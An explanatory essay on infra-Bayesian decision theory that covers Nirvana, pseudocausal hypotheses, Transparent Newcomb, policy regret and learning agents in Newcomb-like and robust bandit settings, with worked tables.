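Newcomb's problem includes no unlimited reward, so adding one looks like a trick. Kosoy says on AXRP that she first introduced it as "a kind of ad hoc thing". She defends it by noting that the agent will never observe anything that conflicts with it. If the Predictor is always right, no agent ever proves a forecast wrong, so an agent may assume anything about what would happen if it did.

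She and Appel later expressed the same idea without a reward. When the agent acts against the forecast, the set of distributions over what happens next can be empty, which marks the event as impossible. Removing members from a set can only raise its minimum or leave it unchanged, and mathematicians take the minimum of an empty set to be infinite. The unlimited value then follows from the worst-case rule.

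*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses probabilities that may add up to less than 1 and reads the missing part as the probability of a contradiction. It measures outcomes by losses between 0 and 1, so the missing part adds no loss, and a contradiction counts as if it were the best outcome in the problem. In counterfactual mugging, the best outcome is the $10,000. If the agent pays and "refuse" is written in, its value is therefore

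0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000

With the true forecast it is $4,950. Nature still picks the true forecast, but only by a margin of $50.

A finite reward doesn't always work as well. Suppose the coin lands tails only 1% of the time. A policy of paying is then worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $100 = $9,899, but nature can reduce this to 0.01 × $10,000 = $100 by keeping the false forecast. The agent still prefers paying to refusing, but it would wrongly accept $500 to stay out of the game. An unlimited reward avoids this mistake. Repetition can also help, because a contradiction ends play and spares the agent the losses of all remaining rounds.

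It is more natural to call a wrong prediction impossible than to reward it. The modeller still has to specify which events are impossible, but Newcomb's problem already includes the assumption that the Predictor is right.

### From the whole world to the agent's own view

Kosoy and Appel have also derived Nirvana from the more general question of how to translate between two ways of describing the world. A hypothesis can describe the world from outside, as a set of distributions over complete histories in which the agent's actions are events like any others. It can also describe the world from the agent's point of view, by specifying what follows from each policy, as a belief function does. The obvious way to translate the first description into the second is to update it on the fact that the agent follows a given policy.

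The infra-Bayesian update requires a value for the histories it excludes. In the urn example, this was what the agent would have won if the ball had been yellow. When the agent updates on its own choice, the excluded histories are those in which it chooses something else, and it no longer has any reason to care what it would have received in them. It could assign them all the lowest possible value, or assign them all the highest.

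Suppose values run from 0 to 1, and an act is worth 0.5 whenever the agent performs it. One distribution gives the act a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8.

| Value of excluded histories | Act has probability 0.2 | Act has probability 0.8 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With a value of 0, the worst case comes from the distribution in which the agent rarely performs the act, which is a poor guide to the act's consequences. Kosoy and Appel therefore choose the highest value, 1, so that the worst case comes from the distribution in which the agent usually performs it. This is Nirvana again, because a history that conflicts with what the agent does counts as the best possible outcome.

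Viewed from outside, Newcomb's problem with a perfect Predictor allows two histories. In one, the Predictor forecasts one-boxing, and the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. In the other, it forecasts two-boxing, and the agent takes both and gets $1,000. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which history is real. Updating on "the agent takes one box" leaves the first history unchanged and gives the second the highest possible value, so the worst case is $1,000,000. Updating on "the agent takes both" likewise gives a worst case of $1,000. These values match the Nirvana table, but no one had to add a reward to get them.

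The translation goes wrong if the outside description contains only one distribution. Kosoy and Appel show this with a variant of the cosmic-ray case that Yudkowsky and Soares used against EDT. An agent can take a left-hand path worth 0.4 or a right-hand path worth 0.5. A cosmic ray may reverse its decision and damage it, which makes the outcome worth 0. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left, and believes it would go right only because of a ray. Then:

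Going left = 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006

Going right = 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999

Under EDT, this agent would go left, because going right is evidence of a ray. The infra-Bayesian agent goes right only because it was sure it wouldn't, and almost all of the 0.999 is credit for contradicting that belief. An agent that reasoned this way might start a war only because it was confident it never would.

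The remedy is to include a distribution for each action the agent might intend. The agent intends to go left in the first and right in the second, and a ray interferes 0.1% of the time in each. In the worst case, going left is now worth 0.4006 and going right 0.5005, so the agent goes right, this time for a good reason. If going right caused the ray, the second distribution would make a ray certain for an agent that goes right. Going right would then be worth 0, so the agent would go left.

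Kosoy and Appel think this uncertainty about the agent's own choice is appropriate. An agent can inspect any prediction it makes about itself and then do something else, so its decision behaves like the move of an opponent who has already read its beliefs.

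## False predictions that the agent can never expose

Nature avoids a false forecast only if the agent has some chance of acting against it. The agent always has that chance in Newcomb's problem, because it faces the same choice whatever the Predictor has done, but it may not have that chance in the Transparent Newcomb problem.

Suppose there are two glass boxes, one of which holds $1. A Predictor who is never wrong puts $100 in the other box if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1 behind on seeing the $100. Otherwise it leaves that box empty. Judged in advance, the best policies take only the $100 box when it is full. The agent has four possible policies, so Kosoy and Appel's construction needs four environments. In the table, "one, both" means taking one box on seeing the $100 and both on seeing an empty box. The columns show the forecast written into each environment.

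| Agent's policy | One, one | One, both | Both, one | Both, both | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, one | $100 | $100 | $0 | Nirvana | $0 |
| One, both | $100 | $100 | Nirvana | $1 | $1 |
| Both, one | Nirvana | Nirvana | $0 | Nirvana | $0 |
| Both, both | Nirvana | Nirvana | Nirvana | $1 | $1 |

An agent whose policy is "one, both" would get $100 from the Predictor in the story. But nature can write in "both, both", and then events go as follows:

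1. The Predictor expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the $100, so it leaves the box empty.
2. The agent sees the empty box and takes both, as its policy requires.
3. The forecast for an empty box was also "both", so the agent has contradicted nothing and doesn't reach Nirvana.
4. The agent leaves with $1.

The forecast is false only about what the agent would do on seeing the $100, which it never sees in this environment. The policy's worst case is therefore $1, the same as for always taking both boxes, so the two policies tie under the rule. If someone paid the agent a cent to adopt the policy of always taking both, it would accept and end up with $1.01 instead of $100.

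### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

Kosoy and Appel distinguish three kinds of hypothesis by how the agent's policy may affect what happens:

- A causal hypothesis comes from a set of environments that respond only to the agent's actions. It may include Nirvana.
- A pseudocausal hypothesis has no Nirvana, and what happens under it can't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising.
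- An acausal hypothesis has no Nirvana either, but it may depend on the whole policy, including the agent's responses in situations that never arise.

The exact condition for a pseudocausal hypothesis uses the belief function Θ, which assigns each policy a set of distributions over histories. For any two policies π and π′ and any distribution μ:

if μ is in Θ(π), and π′ could produce every history that μ allows, then μ is in Θ(π′)

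Perfect Transparent Newcomb violates this condition. The set for "both, both" contains the distribution in which the box is certainly empty and the agent takes both. An agent following "one, both" would also take both on seeing an empty box, so the condition requires the set for "one, both" to contain that distribution too. But a perfect Predictor fills the box for this agent, so the set should contain only the history in which the agent sees the $100 and takes one box. Adding the empty-box distribution to satisfy the condition makes the worst case $1 again.

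Kosoy and Appel's method of recovering environments from a belief function by adding Nirvana works for every pseudocausal hypothesis. The construction with fixed forecasts therefore works for every problem in this table except the last two:

| Problem | Kind of hypothesis it needs |
|---|---|
| Bets on an urn filled in advance | Causal |
| Newcomb's problem with an opaque box | Causal |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pseudocausal |
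| XOR blackmail with a 1% chance of termites | Pseudocausal |
| Transparent Newcomb, Predictor sometimes errs | Pseudocausal |
| Transparent Newcomb, Predictor never errs | Acausal |
| Parfit's driver in the desert, if she never errs | Acausal |

Newcomb's problem is in the causal group because the agent observes nothing before it chooses, so an ordinary environment that pays $1,000,000 for one act and $1,000 for the other would give the agent exactly the same experience. Kosoy and Appel list the problem as pseudocausal, which is also correct, because every causal hypothesis without Nirvana meets the pseudocausal condition. "Causal" here describes what the agent can observe and doesn't imply that choosing one box puts the money there.

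Counterfactual mugging can't be causal in this sense without Nirvana, because the payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. But the coin can always land tails, which would expose a false forecast, so the problem is pseudocausal.

### When a perfect Predictor causes trouble

Kosoy and Appel's rule of thumb is that a perfect Predictor causes trouble when the agent has to give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible, but not when the agent has to accept a loss in a bad situation to make that situation impossible.

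*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* includes a variant that shows the first half of the rule. The boxes are the same and the Predictor is still perfect, but it now leaves the second box empty if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty. The best policy is to take only the second box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Taking only an empty box earns nothing, but an agent with this policy never has to do it, because it always finds the $100 and leaves with $101. If nature supplies the false forecast that this agent would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty, the agent finds that box empty, proves the forecast wrong by taking only that box, and reaches Nirvana.

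In the original version, the false forecast keeps the agent out of that situation. The consequences can be severe. If Parfit's driver wrongly forecasts that the agent won't pay her, she leaves it in the desert, and it never reaches the city where it would have paid.

The rule of thumb does not quite match the formal condition. In the variant, nature could also wrongly predict that an agent who always takes both boxes would take only one on seeing an empty box. The agent would then find the $100, take both boxes, and never expose the mistake, so the variant is acausal by the condition above. But the mistake gives the agent $101 instead of $1, so a nature that minimises the agent's payoff would not make it. The choice depends on whether an unexposed mistake can hurt an agent with the best policy.

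### Three repairs

One repair is to let the Predictor err. Suppose that when it forecasts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the $100, it still fills the box 1% of the time. If nature writes in "both, both" against an agent whose policy is "one, both", the agent now has a 1% chance of seeing the $100, taking one box and reaching Nirvana. That chance has unlimited expected value, so nature avoids the false forecast, and the policy is worth $100. Always taking both boxes is worth

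0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2

Any error rate above zero, even one in a billion, has this effect. At exactly zero, the value of "one, both" falls from $100 to $1. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think a Predictor's infallibility makes a difference in Newcomb's problem, and attributes this belief to a well-documented cognitive illusion. In the transparent version, an agent facing a real Predictor would gain or lose almost nothing if a very rare error became impossible, so the sudden fall is a defect of the construction.

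Another repair keeps the Predictor perfect and makes the agent explore. A random device occasionally makes the agent do the opposite of what it intended, and the Predictor knows when this will happen. Nature's forecast is now about the agent's intentions, and the agent reaches Nirvana if it intends something other than what was forecast. Suppose nature writes in "both, both" against an agent that intends "one, both". When the device triggers exploration, the Predictor expects the agent to intend to take both boxes but end up taking one, so it fills the box. The agent sees the $100 and intends to take one box. The device makes it take both, but its intention has already contradicted the forecast.

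If the agent explores 1% of the time, intending "one, both" is worth $99 and intending "both, both" is worth $1.99. Intending "one, both" earns a dollar less than $100 because, when the agent explores, the Predictor leaves the box empty and the device makes the agent take only that box. The repair also assumes that the agent can always tell what it intended.

The remaining repair keeps the story and changes the mathematics. Kosoy and Appel define a surmeasure as an ordinary measure, which assigns probability-like weights to histories, together with a label that marks each history ending in Nirvana as possible or impossible. Any such history with positive weight must be marked possible. One with zero weight can be marked possible too, as if its probability were greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. Nature must avoid every surmeasure that marks Nirvana as possible.

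Under this repair, the environment with "both, both" written in gives the agent an empty box with probability 1, but a full box remains an infinitesimal possibility. An agent that would take only the full box could then show the forecast to be false, so nature does not choose this environment against it. The policy "one, both" is worth exactly $100, and always taking both is worth exactly $1. This repair does not require the Predictor or the agent to make mistakes.

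Kosoy and Appel arrive at infinitesimals by considering ever smaller error rates, so the addition is less arbitrary than it can look. Suppose the prediction is "both, both", the agent's actual policy is "one, both", and the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% to 0.01% and so on. The environment has unlimited value for the agent at every step. But under the usual measure of distance between distributions, these environments converge to one in which the box is certainly empty, where the value is $1. If nature may choose the limit of any such sequence, the bad case is possible again.

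Kosoy and Appel therefore change the distance so that two measures stay apart if they disagree about whether some history ending in Nirvana is possible. The sequence then approaches a different limit, in which the box is certainly empty and Nirvana is still marked as possible. They prove that adding all the missing limits of this kind gives exactly the surmeasures. They also show that the new distance matches a third description, which directly specifies the sets of measures that count as neighbourhoods. They call the approaches equivalent in this sense. A Predictor who errs, an agent who explores and a surmeasure do not all describe the same problem, as the different payoffs above show, and Kosoy and Appel don't claim that they do.

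Acausal hypotheses are also equivalent to sets of environments that use surmeasures, because each can be translated into the other without loss. An agent can therefore record directly that "one, both" leads to $100 and "both, both" to $1, without using environments, though this kind of model is less familiar. Kosoy and Appel later proved that any well-behaved model that moves from state to state in response to the agent's actions gives a pseudocausal hypothesis, apart from a possible shift and change of scale. To represent an acausal problem in this step-by-step form, the agent must also adjust the starting state to fit its own policy.

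### Probabilities that add up to less than one

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces Nirvana with missing probability, which stands for a contradiction and counts as the best outcome. Its basic object is a contribution, which gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, with a total of at most 1. A supracontribution is a set of contributions that meets four conditions:

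- It contains the contribution that gives every outcome 0.
- It contains the limit of any sequence of its members.
- It contains every mixture of its members.
- If it contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one, meaning one that gives no outcome a higher number.

"Fuzzy" means that a distribution can partially belong to the set. Its degree of membership is the largest number by which one can multiply its probabilities and still have a member of the set. In an ordinary credal set, a distribution is either a member or not.

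The agent measures outcomes by a loss L between 0 and 1 and assumes the member that makes its expected loss largest:

expected loss = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(x) × L(x)

Adding smaller contributions to the set never changes the maximum, because they can only lower the sum.

In a model of a problem with a Predictor, the state of the world includes a forecast policy and everything the agent has observed so far. At the start, any forecast is admissible. If the agent acts as forecast, the problem's rules give the probabilities of what it observes next. If it acts otherwise, the only contribution left is the one that assigns 0 to every outcome, and the history ends there. When an episode ends, any forecast is again admissible for the next one.

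For a single round of perfect Transparent Newcomb, this model gives the same tie as before. If the loss is 0 for $100, 0.99 for $1 and 1 for $0, then "one, both" and "both, both" each have a worst-case loss of 0.99, because nature can choose "both, both" as the prediction against either policy.

The post's definition of pseudocausality applies to problems rather than hypotheses. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π\* such that any policy which, when correctly forecast, leads only to histories consistent with π\* is also optimal. Perfect Transparent Newcomb fails this test. If the agent's policy is "both, both", the box is always empty and the agent takes both. That history is consistent with the optimal policy "one, both", but "both, both" isn't optimal. The other optimal policy, "one, one", fails because of "both, one". The variant in which the forecast concerns an empty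 box passes, although it fails Kosoy and Appel's earlier condition. The new definition is closer to the rule of thumb because it ignores unexposed mistakes that don't harm an agent with the best policy.

### What repetition adds

Because a contradiction now counts only as much as the best outcome, a small error rate no longer repairs a single round. Suppose again that the Predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time. The best outcome is now $101, so if nature writes in "both, both" against "one, both", the agent's value is

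0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2

The true forecast would give the agent $100, so nature prefers the false one, and the policy ties with always taking both boxes. In a single round, this changes only if a contradiction counts as a payoff of at least $9,901. Kosoy and Appel prove more generally that if a forecast has a large effect on what happens, either the agent must have a large chance of exposing it or a contradiction must be worth far more than any ordinary outcome.

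Repetition supplies the large chance. A contradiction in any round removes the whole history from the calculation, including losses from earlier rounds. Nature can use the false forecast in every round, in some rounds or in none. With the same boxes and the same 1% error rate, its best mixture leaves the agent with the following guaranteed average per round, counting a contradiction as $101:

| Rounds | "One, both" | "Both, both" |
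|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 2 | $2.99 | $2.00 |
| 100 | $64.39 | $2.00 |
| 1,000 | $96.99 | $2.00 |
| 10,000 | $100.00 | $2.00 |

Two rounds are enough to break the tie. Over 1,000 rounds, nature does best to use the false forecast about 90 times and then stop, because each further use removes more probability than the extra harm makes up for. Over 10,000 rounds, nature does best never to use the false forecast.

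The post proves that this happens in every pseudocausal problem. Each round counts γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ is below 1. As γ approaches 1 and the distant future counts for more, the lowest worst-case loss in the model approaches the lowest loss in the problem, where the Predictor is as accurate as stated. Policies that become optimal in the model as γ approaches 1 also become optimal in the problem.

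The proof considers an agent that uses π\* in every round. Whenever nature picks a forecast that makes this agent do worse than the optimum, at least a fixed share of the remaining probability disappears. After m such rounds, at most α^m remains, for some α below 1. If m is large, almost no probability is left to contribute to the expected loss. If m is small, the bad rounds are a negligible part of a long future. Nature therefore can't do lasting harm with false forecasts.

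The theorem doesn't cover a Predictor who never errs in the transparent problem. Nature can write in "both, both" in every round. The agent then never sees the $100 and gets $1 a round forever, and no probability ever disappears.

### Whether the method only returns its assumption

In an online exchange with Kosoy, a critic objected that infra-Bayesianism contributes nothing to solving Newcomb's problem. The critic argued that the modeller gives certain cases infinite value so that the worst-case rule will ignore them, when it would be simpler to cross them out by hand. The critic took the method's failure in Transparent Newcomb as confirmation that it only returns what the modeller put in.

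This is largely right for a single round of Newcomb's problem, since EDT gives the same answer once the impossible cases are excluded. The version with missing probability amounts to crossing out those cases. This removes the objection that Nirvana is artificial, but the objection that the answer was already in the input still stands.

The failure in the transparent problem, however, counts against the critic's explanation. If the method just returned the assumption that the Predictor is right, it would rule out every environment with a false forecast, and "one, both" would be worth $100. It fails because it assumes only that the agent never acts against the forecast, which leaves in place any false forecast the agent has no chance to contradict. The theorem on repeated problems shows when this weaker assumption is enough to do as well as if every forecast were true. That result covers a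 whole class of problems, and the modeller did not build it in. The objection does apply to an agent that solves the perfect case by recording in its belief function that "one, both" leads to $100, since the modeller has then supplied the link between policy and box that was in question.

Kosoy replied that it matters more how an agent performs when it has to learn what kind of problem it faces. She was inclined to think that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed in problems that aren't pseudocausal. The updateless policy specifies what an agent does after an observation that is impossible under its own hypothesis. But an agent that learns should drop the hypothesis after such an observation, and then it has no reason to follow a policy based on it. She therefore proposed pseudocausality as one condition for a decision problem to be fair, much as one would not blame a decision theory for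 losing to a rule that picks acts alphabetically when a Predictor rewards only that rule.

The comparison is imperfect because the Predictor with the glass boxes looks only at what the agent would do, not at how it reasons. The critic said that a learning agent should be able to solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that this is provably impossible but gave no proof. She also corrected herself, noting that a natural model of the repeated transparent problem does lead the agent to take one box in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later version of the theory in which the agent's own computation is part of the world it describes. That agent still departs from updateless choice in other problems. If a Predictor fills a box only for agents who would take one box whichever of two buttons they pressed, the agent may take both boxes, because it doesn't regard the version that pressed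 the other button as itself.

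## Learning when the environment responds to the agent's policy

Kosoy defends infra-Bayesianism by appealing to agents that have to learn what kind of problem they face. In the cases so far, the agent knew the Predictor's rule from the start. An agent that has to discover the rule by trial sees what its chosen act earns in each round, but not what another act would have earned.

The simplest model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slot machines. In each round the agent pulls one of several arms and receives a reward. Newcomb's problem becomes a bandit if the agent plays it over and over without knowing how the Predictor decides. Suppose that the opaque box holds $10 when it is full and the clear box always holds $5. Three kinds of opponent might fill the opaque box:

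- An oblivious opponent settles the contents for every round before play begins.
- An adaptive opponent reacts to what the agent did in earlier rounds, for example by filling the box whenever the agent took one box last time.
- A policy reader reacts to the rule the agent is using now, including any probabilities in it, but can't foresee how a random choice will turn out.

If the oblivious opponent fills half the boxes, an agent that never varies its choice earns the following average per round, leaving out the first:

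| Opponent | Always one box | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $5 | $10 |
| Adaptive, copies the last act | $10 | $5 |
| Policy reader | $10 | $5 |

The adaptive opponent and the policy reader differ in how quickly they respond when the agent changes its mind. If an agent that has one-boxed for a long time decides to take both boxes, it gets $15 against the adaptive opponent, which leaves the box empty only in the next round. The policy reader leaves the box empty in the same round that the agent switches.

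### Two ways to measure regret

Researchers judge a learner by its regret, the gap between its total reward and the total the best alternative would have received. A learner does well if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

Against an oblivious opponent, the best alternative is easy to define. The contents of every box are settled, so one can add up what each act would have earned. Against an adaptive opponent there are two candidates, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, set side by side. Let X₁, X₂ and so on be the agent's acts, and let the reward r in round t depend on all the acts up to that round. In terms of rewards, the two measures are:

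Standard regret = max over y of E Σ [r(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) − r(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ)]

Policy regret = max over y of Σ r(y, …, y, y) − E Σ r(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ)

Standard regret replaces the agent's act in each round but keeps the history the opponent reacted to, whereas policy regret replaces the whole sequence of acts, so the opponent reacts to the new sequence.

Standard regret and policy regret rank the choices in opposite order when the opponent copies the agent's last act. An agent that always takes both boxes earns $5 a round. It has no standard regret, because one-boxing would have earned nothing with the same box contents, but its policy regret is $5 a round, because always one-boxing would have earned $10. An agent that always one-boxes has no policy regret, but its standard regret is $5 a round, because taking both boxes would have earned $15 with the same contents.

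Standard regret compares acts as a causalist does in a single round of Newcomb's problem, with the contents of the box held fixed. In repeated rounds, even a causalist should reject this comparison, because today's act causes tomorrow's box to be full or empty. Arora and colleagues describe the baseline as the reward in a situation that can't occur, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of acts while the player secretly plays another. They add that a learner can get low standard regret by lowering the rewards of the alternatives it is compared with. If the opponent responds to some act by rewarding nothing in the next round, repeating that act keeps regret low, since no alternative would have earned more. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds that standard regret has no natural interpretation once the opponent adapts.

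Policy regret is the more sensible measure, but no learner can keep it low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent whose rewards depend only on the learner's first act. Any learner has some act that it takes first with positive probability. The opponent gives a reward of 1 in the first round whatever the learner does, and 1 in every later round unless the learner began with that act, in which case all later rewards are 0. If the learner chooses between two first acts with a fair coin and plays 1,000 rounds, it earns on average 499.5 less than it would have by always taking the other act. Its standard regret is still zero, because within each round both acts earn the same reward.

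*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) gives a similar construction for an opponent who reacts to the agent's first policy. The agent could earn more only if it could "go back in time and select a different policy". Here the earlier choice did cause the later losses, but the agent had no way of knowing that it would.

A learner can do better if the opponent has a limited memory. Arora and colleagues consider opponents who react only to the last m acts. They adapt an ordinary learning algorithm to such opponents by making it repeat each act for a block of rounds and learn from the block's average reward. Suppose the opponent copies the last act and each block lasts 100 rounds. A one-boxing block then earns $9.90 a round even if it follows a two-boxing block, because the box is empty only in the first round. A two-boxing block that follows one-boxing earns $5.10 a round.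 The learner can tell from these averages that one-boxing is better, whereas a single round of two-boxing after one-boxing would have earned $15 and made two-boxing look better.

Repeating acts slows learning. For a fixed number of arms, Arora and colleagues convert an algorithm whose standard regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds T into one whose policy regret grows as T^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, the two regrets are 1,000 and 10,000 after a million rounds. In both cases, the average regret per round approaches zero as T grows.

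### Learners that score acts

Blocks may also help an agent deal with a policy reader, since an agent that keeps one policy for a while can see how much reward that policy earns. Most reinforcement learning algorithms instead estimate the value of each act in each situation and favour the acts with the highest estimates.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied what such value-based learners do when rewards depend directly on the policy, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In their example, a company tests a self-driving car that switches at random between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which style it is using that day. Careful driving may perform better in this trial. But if the company then makes every car careful, other drivers learn that they can cut in front, and journeys take longer than the trial suggested.

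Their version of Newcomb's problem has the payoffs used above, 10 for the opaque box and 5 for the clear one. The Predictor knows the probability p with which the agent one-boxes and fills the box with that probability. So:

Value of taking one box = 10p

Value of taking both = 15p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 10p

Value of the policy = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing | One box | Both boxes | Policy as a whole |
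|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Taking both boxes scores 5 more than taking one under every policy, yet the best policy is always to take one. A learner that compares acts therefore moves towards the top row of the table, where it always takes both boxes, and it earns less the more it follows its estimates.

Bell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Suppose a learner's estimates become accurate if its policy settles down, and in the long run it almost always takes the act with the highest estimate. Then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose acts all still look best to an agent that follows it. If it settled on any other policy, it would eventually estimate that another act was better and change its policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes.

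The proof requires the learner to keep trying every act. A learner that stops exploring can settle on one-boxing just because it never found out that taking both would have earned 15.

The theorem also covers only the policies a learner can settle on, and a learner may earn well without settling. Suppose a learner keeps a running average for each act, takes the act with the higher average, and tries the other in one round out of a hundred. If it has been one-boxing for a long time, its average for one box is about 10. When it tries taking both, it earns about 15, which can lift the average for that act above 10, so the learner switches. The Predictor reads the new policy and leaves the box empty, so taking both now earns about 5. After a round or two the average falls back below 10 and the learner returns to one-boxing. It takes one box in about 98% of rounds, which Bell and colleagues' conditions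 on long-run frequencies allow. A learner that starts out taking both boxes does worse, because the box is almost always empty when it tries one-boxing.

A softmax learner, which gradually shifts its probabilities towards the act with the higher estimate, doesn't get this benefit. Whatever its current probabilities, its estimate for taking both boxes is 5 higher than for taking one, so as it relies more on its estimates, it ends up taking both every time.

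In other problems the learner can't settle on a policy. The only ratifiable policy in Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus is an even mix of the two cities, and a learner that nearly always takes the act with the higher estimate never plays an even mix. Softmax learners do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which fleeing to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0 when Death is waiting there. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is then to flee with probability 2/3. Over tens of thousands of simulated runs of 5,000 rounds each, the learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

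Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts and proved that a softmax learner's policy almost surely never converges in it. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each act with equal probability, but whenever the learner comes close to doing so, further learning moves its policy away again. Rock-paper-scissors seems to have the same effect if the opponent copies the agent's probabilities and the penalty for a loss is ten times the reward for a win. In simulations, the learners kept cycling between the three moves, though nobody has proved that they must.

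These results depend on a Predictor who reads the agent's probabilities of choosing each act. Bell and colleagues note that if the Predictor instead forecasts the act with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the learner faces an ordinary problem. With 90% accuracy, one-boxing earns 9 on average and taking both earns 6, so comparing average payoffs gives the right answer. This may be why *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reported that unmodified learners reached the choice with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem.

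*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, widens the class of environments to include those that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. As a remedy, Bell and colleagues point to learners that estimate the value of whole policies. Such a learner would choose by the values in the last column of the table above, and so would one-box. The difficulty is the number of policies, since an agent with two acts in each of ten situations has 1,024 deterministic policies, and randomising adds more.

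### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built a policy-scoring agent of this kind, which applies the worst-case rule to a list of candidate policies. They tested it on Newcomb's problem with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the clear one, against a Predictor who reads the policy with 50% to 100% accuracy. The two choices pay equally at 55% accuracy. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took both boxes below that point and one box above it.

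Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the Predictor's accuracy, so it did not discover any of this by trial. They write that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". The experiment confirms that the program computes the right policy when given a correct description, which is much easier than finding that description.

Learning is also absent from Aryal and colleagues' test of Knightian uncertainty. One arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picks new probabilities in every round. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees 0.4 on average, and would do so even if the first arm had paid more every time. They defend this on the grounds that an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive. The Bayesian agents that did worse in this test were certain of one extreme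 pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the ranges would also choose the second arm.

The agent does learn in the third experiment, the trap bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the arms differ only in these probabilities. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm is also a trap that occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky as well.

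| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A "greedy" agent always takes the act with the highest expected value. Bayesian agents that explored more did about as badly with the wrong prior, at 64.5%.

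The regrets fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trap has a 1% chance of catastrophe. One pull of the trap then loses 9.6 on average compared with the other arm, and one pull of the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4. So in mostly risky worlds the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trap once and then avoided it, as a Bayesian with the right prior did. In mostly safe worlds it typically spent 99 of the 100 rounds on the worse arm, because it avoided the arm that might be a trap and so never gathered the evidence that it was safe.

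Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how wrong the prior is likely to be. If we treat the medians as rough averages, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than the Bayesian agent with a prior of 1% when more than about 6% of worlds are risky. The main comparison, 4% with 65%, comes from a prior that was wrong by a factor of 99.

Nothing in the trap bandit reacts to the agent's policy, so the experiments so far have included learning and policy readers only separately. Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that their regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

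### Regret measured against a guarantee

Proofs of low regret usually assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent smaller than the world it belongs to can't hold such a hypothesis. The assumption is even harder to satisfy when the environment contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a game in which Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. The strategy that learns well against everything in the class may lie outside it, in which case Alice's and Bob's assumptions are both false if they both use that strategy.

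Kosoy and her co-authors therefore let a hypothesis describe the environment only in part. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every act x. Nature first picks the true hypothesis from a class known to the agent. In each round the agent chooses an act x, nature picks any distribution in h(x), and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. Nature may base its pick on everything that has happened so far. With h as the true hypothesis, the regret after T rounds is:

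V = max over x of (min over P in h(x) of expected reward)

Regret = T × V − expected total reward

V is what an agent could guarantee per round if it knew the true hypothesis but not nature's choices. This avoids the problem with standard regret, because the guarantee holds however nature would have reacted to a different sequence of acts. It is also a lower target. Against the opponent who punishes the first act forever, any true hypothesis must allow every act to earn nothing in later rounds, so the guarantee is zero and every learner meets it. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, accepts this weaker form of regret in order to assume less about the environment.

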